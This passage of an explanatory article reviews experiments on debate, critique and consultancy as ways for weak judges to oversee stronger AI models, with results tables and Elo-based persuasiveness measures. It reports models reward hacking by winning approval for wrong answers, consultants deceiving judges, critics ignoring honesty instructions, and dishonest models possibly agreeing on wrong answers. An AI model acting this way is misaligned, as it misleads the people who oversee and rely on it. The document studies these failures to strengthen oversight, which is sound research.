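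The critics also had no reason to deceive anyone. Their instructions for the programming problems described a collaborative review in which the proposer and critic could both win. The judges in the successful pairings were about as accurate as the critic, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly. A judge is most needed when the critic might be dishonest, and this experiment didn't test that.

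Errors in the answer key can also distort results on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. In an earlier experiment on *BigCodeBench*, a popular programming benchmark, judges in debates accepted 90% of the solutions marked incorrect, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this mainly to faulty tests and unclear instructions, and found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and the last day, but for 1 to 10 January the test required nine dates instead of ten. As a result, the judge was marked wrong for accepting reasonable programs.

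The researchers also avoided mathematics problems graded only on the final answer, because in pilot debates a model could reach the right number by bad reasoning, and a critic who exposed that reasoning would then lead the judge to reject the correct answer.

### Settling the disagreement instead of debating it

If a weak judge struggles to decide between two arguments, the advocates could settle more of the dispute themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two models start with different answers of their own. In each round, they look for the crux, the premise or step they disagree on, and then each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge gives the final answer.

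The 620 questions were expert-level and multiple-choice, and exactly one of the two models had first answered each correctly. The table averages the accuracy of two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, over three datasets. In double consultancy here, each model argues for its own answer without seeing the other's arguments.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
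| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Better of the two models alone | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Judges scored about 50% with debate, far above the unaided judge, but they could have scored about the same by guessing, because the debaters had already narrowed the choice to two answers, one of them right. Double consultancy did better on average, so the debaters' replies to each other seem to have made their arguments harder for these judges to use.

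Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and dataset, but the judge contributed little to this result. Across the three datasets combined, each pair of models reached agreement on at least 96% of its questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer at least 99% of the time. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on which model changed its answer. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, using Claude's first answer would have been more accurate.

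The researchers assume that both models are trying to find the truth. Two dishonest models could agree on a wrong answer, and a judge that almost always accepts agreement wouldn't catch them. Honest models can also talk each other into a mistake, which the researchers call an agreement trap.

The researchers tested the effect of the judge's ability only with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the format helped the weakest judge but not the two stronger ones. The comparison used 367 questions, so the stronger judges' small losses could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that stronger judges may learn something from the conflict itself. Another possibility is that the choice of format affects them less.

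### Choosing a format when the judge can see everything

A developer who can give the judge the source material should do that before arranging a debate. If the judge still makes too many mistakes, a single critique is the natural next step, because it takes few resources and helped as much as a full debate in the pairings where debate worked.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing this first on a small set of problems with known answers. The developer compares the critic's verdicts with the unaided judge's, then reads some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Recording how often the stronger model is right without any oversight would also be useful, since the disagreement experiments show that a format can beat debate and still be less accurate than the stronger model alone. If the critic is no better than the judge, a stronger critic is likely to help more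 than extra rounds.

In many real tasks, the judge has access to all the evidence but no time to read everything. A person overseeing an AI programmer, for example, may be able to open every file it changed and see every command it ran. A critic who points to one suspicious edit then does much the same job as a debater who quotes one decisive line from a hidden story, so the hidden-story results may be a better guide here than the puzzle results. Elasky and colleagues plan to test debates about such records, and about research proposals and other work with no definite answer key. The test they recommend will be harder to run on that last kind of work, because a developer would first need reliable verdicts on a sample of proposals to compare with the critic's.

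## What happens as the advocates become more persuasive?

Developers who use one of these formats for training reward an advocate whenever the judge picks its answer. The advocate should then become more persuasive, either by finding better evidence or by misleading the judge more skilfully. A format that works with today's advocates could stop working after training. To test this, researchers have made advocates more persuasive and checked whether judges become more or less accurate.

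### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

Khan and colleagues measure a debater's persuasiveness by its win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they have two debaters argue every question twice, swapping sides, and average the results. If a debater wins 80% of debates with one set of answers and 30% after the swap, its average is 55%, and it counts as slightly more persuasive than its opponent. Nobody needs to know which answers are right, so a developer could use this measure on questions that no person can answer.

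To compare many debaters at once, Khan and colleagues use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the ratings of two debaters, then:

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁) ÷ 400))

A debater rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to win 64% of the time. The figure is 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the researchers set the rating of an ordinary copy of Claude 2.1 to zero.

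They did have an answer key for the stories, which let them give each debater two further ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect answers. The gap between these ratings is the advantage a debater gets from having the truth on its side. When a model debates a copy of itself, its general skill cancels out and only this advantage remains:

judge accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−advantage ÷ 400))

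If a model scores 200 points higher when defending the truth than when defending falsehoods, the judge's predicted accuracy is 76%. If the two scores are equal, the predicted accuracy is 50%, however persuasive the model is. More persuasive debaters therefore make the judge more accurate only if they improve more at defending the truth than at defending falsehoods.

### Selecting the most persuasive draft

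In their main experiments, Khan and colleagues used debaters they had not trained and relied mostly on picking the most persuasive of several drafts, as in the main comparison. This method is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of drafts. Raising N makes the debater more persuasive without changing the underlying model.

In one example, a debater has to argue that the narrator of a story doesn't regard a supposed alien called Gorb as a hero. Two of its drafts quote the narrator dismissing Gorb as a fraud. GPT-4-Turbo gives the debater's answer a probability of 99.98% after reading one draft and 95% after reading the other, so the debater would use the one that got 99.98%.

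The researchers also tried having a model criticize a draft so that the debater could revise it. This made debaters more persuasive than they were without help, but best-of-N worked better for the same number of model calls. GPT-4-Turbo gained nothing from going beyond 16 drafts, but the researchers had made its drafts more random at that point, which may have lowered their quality.

### A tournament of twenty debaters

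Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters by combining four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. Running all 190 possible pairings would have been expensive, so each debater played four matches in a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs competitors with similar records. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates.

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged these debates more accurately as the debaters' ratings rose. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the same trend as judges, but both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo.

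Better use of quotes may explain much of this. Weaker debaters more often repeated quotes or made them up, while stronger ones used longer quotes that the software could verify. A debater who gets better at finding genuine evidence should benefit more when defending the right answer, because the story usually contains more evidence for it.

Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged debates more accurately when it also picked the debaters' drafts than when GPT-4-Base picked them. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also stronger. Selection could favour arguments that exploit the judge's blind spots, especially when the same model does both, but at this level of selection it seems to have favoured good evidence more than tricks.

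### Why better consultants made the judge less accurate

Consultancy showed the reverse trend, with the judge's accuracy falling as the consultants became more persuasive. Selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending incorrect ones, which left more room for selection to improve the dishonest consultants through deceptive arguments.

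Part of the decline follows from arithmetic. A consultant's win rate is the average of how often the judge accepts its correct and incorrect answers. Once the judge accepts every correct answer, the consultant can win more often only by getting more incorrect answers accepted. For any win rate of at least 50%, this gives:

highest possible accuracy = 150% − win rate

A consultant that wins 75% of the time limits the judge to 75% accuracy, and one that wins 90% limits the judge to 60%. One that always wins leaves the judge at 50%, the same as guessing. Debate has no such limit because one debater's win is always the other's loss. Two equally skilled debaters each win half the time on average, whether the judge is always right or only guessing.

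The limit applies because the experimenters assign the consultant's answer, so the consultant can win more often only by arguing more convincingly for it. An open consultant could also win more often by choosing the right answer more often, which Fabien Roger hopes training would teach it to do.

### Weaker debaters with human judges

Khan and colleagues also tested whether people become less accurate with less persuasive debaters. They collected 519 human verdicts on 32 new questions, using two models with lower ratings than the GPT-4-Turbo debater from the main test:

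| Debater | Drafts per argument | Elo rating from model judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 | 141 |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 | 79 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 | −60 |

With the two weaker debaters, people were less accurate than in any of the batches with GPT-4 models, where their accuracy was between 86% and 92%. The weaker models were also less persuasive as consultants, so people's accuracy depended less on whether the consultant was honest.

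This supports the main result only roughly, because the questions differed between batches and the comparison covers just three models. The ratings also come from model judges, which rated Claude 2.1 above GPT-3.5-Turbo, and people did not seem to agree.

### What the tournament leaves open

The advantage of defending the truth may partly reflect how developers trained these models. Khan and colleagues note that the models tend towards honesty and that debate may not work as well with deceptive ones. A model with this tendency may argue badly for a wrong answer even when a good argument for it exists. If a more capable model lacked the tendency, it could be more persuasive overall but gain less from defending the truth.

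All the questions also came from one kind of task, and software verified the quotes. Without that check, a debater might be more persuasive only because it is better at making things up.

Selection is also a weaker way to make advocates persuasive than training. A debater choosing from 16 drafts can only use arguments that the model already writes fairly often. Training can make rare arguments common, and it can spread an approach that works on one question to thousands of others. To find out whether the trend continues, researchers therefore have to train advocates.

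### The first attempts at training

Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic trained debaters on the hidden stories with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to earn more reward, and described the results in the company's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Each debater wrote one opening statement without seeing the other's, because earlier models had struggled to answer an opponent over several rounds. The winning argument received a reward and the losing one a penalty, both larger when the judge's preference was stronger.

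The debaters became more persuasive, and best-of-N selection improved them further. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on 1,586 questions with known answers. Its accuracy on 500 other questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But he found no strong link between the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from training the judge, not from more persuasive debaters.

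*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported clearer success in 2024, also with the hidden stories. Arnesen, Rein and Michael used a variant of direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write arguments that win and less likely to write ones that lose. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researchers found no significant improvement in judge accuracy with consultants.

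Arnesen and colleagues argue that better debaters should produce better verdicts as long as they improve at refuting arguments as fast as they improve at making them. In the hidden-story setting, debaters often need only the right quote to refute an argument. Their skill at refutation may improve more slowly on a task where explaining a mistake is much harder than making one.

### Training a model to give better answers

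In all these experiments, the researchers assigned the answers, so training could change how well a model argued but not which answer it gave. Developers care more about the answers, because users normally receive a model's answer without any debate. Newer experiments therefore have one model, the solver, write its own solution, which a critic then attacks. The main measure is how often the solution is correct.

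In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used selection to estimate what such training would do. Khan and colleagues had rated each draft against a stand-in for the opponent, whereas Arcadia's method rates each solution after real criticism. Suppose a judge gives solution X a 90% chance of being correct and solution Y 80%. After the strongest criticism of each, the judge's estimates fall to 40% for X and 70% for Y. Selection without a critic would choose X, but Arcadia's method would choose Y.

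For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500, so the experiment covered only 28 questions, in programming, formal mathematics and abstract puzzles. A weaker model acted as the judge.

On the programming questions, solutions selected for the judge's approval were more convincing but less often correct. On the puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy on the programming questions. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the formal mathematics.

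Selecting the critic's most effective arguments made no significant difference. Arcadia suggests that the questions may have been too easy, or the selection of solutions too weak, for a better critic to matter. It also notes that more selection made the estimates noisier, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

### Debate training on mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the 2024 comparison of nine tasks, used actual training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The model learned to play both solver and critic. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

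The judge votes eight times on whether a solution's final answer is correct. If it accepts the solution six times, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in one run that rewarded the solver for matching them. That run served as a ceiling:

| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
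| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answer | 77.3% |

The model scored 72.6 when trained on the judge's verdicts alone, 74.7 when a critic was added, and 77.3 when trained on the true answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last scores. This is also a performance gap recovered, but the floor is a model trained without a critic rather than a naive judge.

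The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing what its developers wanted. With a critic, the solver's accuracy and the judge's agreement with the true answers both stayed close to their peaks for much longer, which makes training with a critic safer.

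### How strong is this evidence?

The two-point gain at the peak is small and comes from comparing four debate runs with three runs that had no critic. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate is better, but caution that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, so each step changed the model less, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore learned more slowly and may have taken longer to learn to mislead the judge. The runs without a critic differed from one another only in their random seeds, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from slower learning.

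It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that stayed fixed while the solver learned did no better than no critic. Arcadia, however, found that an untrained critic was usually enough. The experiments used different tasks and models, and selection puts less pressure on the solver than training does. A fixed critic may help at first and fail once the solver learns to get past it.

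Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses instead of helping the judge find the right answer. Kenton and colleagues expect this unless developers restrict the debaters. In early runs with no length limit on critiques, the critic soon won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

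Instructions alone did not keep the critics honest. One prompt told them to confirm correct solutions, while another told them to find the best evidence against every solution. After training, critics behaved the same way with either prompt because they were rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution.

Incentives can also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem correctly was the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a fairly mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that had only been given a bad prompt.

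A further experiment rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, even when that meant supporting the solver. The critic improved only slowly. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was correct learned to do so reasonably well, so the main difficulty was convincing the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the judge may have been too reluctant to change its mind.

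Another team trained debaters on easier competition mathematics and saw them exploit the judge more. The solver became more accurate in every run, and with a weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic. But in the longer debates, the judge rejected correct solutions more often as training continued. The team ran each version once. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's solver had nearly mastered its problems before training, and think this led the team to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason.

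Both experiments show why judge accuracy and solver accuracy need to be measured separately. A judge that rejects many correct solutions can still help train the solver, as long as correct solutions earn more reward on average than incorrect ones. But it would be a poor choice for deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

### What if the judge is much weaker?

As advocates improve, the gap between them and an unchanged judge grows. Kenton and colleagues simulated a wider gap by stopping the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver learned to mislead this weaker judge sooner than the normal one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both the critic and the reply, the solver became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge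 and a critic.

The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. This fits the idea that a judge relies less on the debaters when it can check the work itself. These results differ from those of Elasky and colleagues, who found no benefit from rebuttals, but their models had not been trained to debate.

The extra round for rebuttal did not fully make up for weakening the judge, whose verdicts still started out less accurate than the normal judge's and got worse at a similar rate. The solver and judge also came from the same family of models, so they probably had more in common than a person would have with a much more capable AI.

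### Which studies include consultancy?

A study can show that a critic improves training without showing that debate is better than consultancy. The comparisons differ:

| Study | How advocates became more persuasive | What the researchers compared debate with |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Selection | Consultancy with assigned answers |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning | A judge that saw no arguments |
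| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Preference training | Several forms of consultancy, including double consultancy |
| Arcadia Alignment | Selection | A solver with no critic |
| Kenton and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | A solver with no critic |

A solver with no critic resembles an open consultant that nobody questions. It chooses its own answer, so it can earn more reward by being right more often, and its accuracy rises at first. Accuracy later declines as the solver gets better at winning approval for wrong answers.

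The evidence that more persuasive advocates help judges in debate but not in consultancy comes from the two studies that tested both formats. Both studies used the same collection of stories and hid the text from the judge. The mathematics experiments suggest that an opponent can also help when the judge sees everything, but none of them trained a consultant to defend assigned answers.
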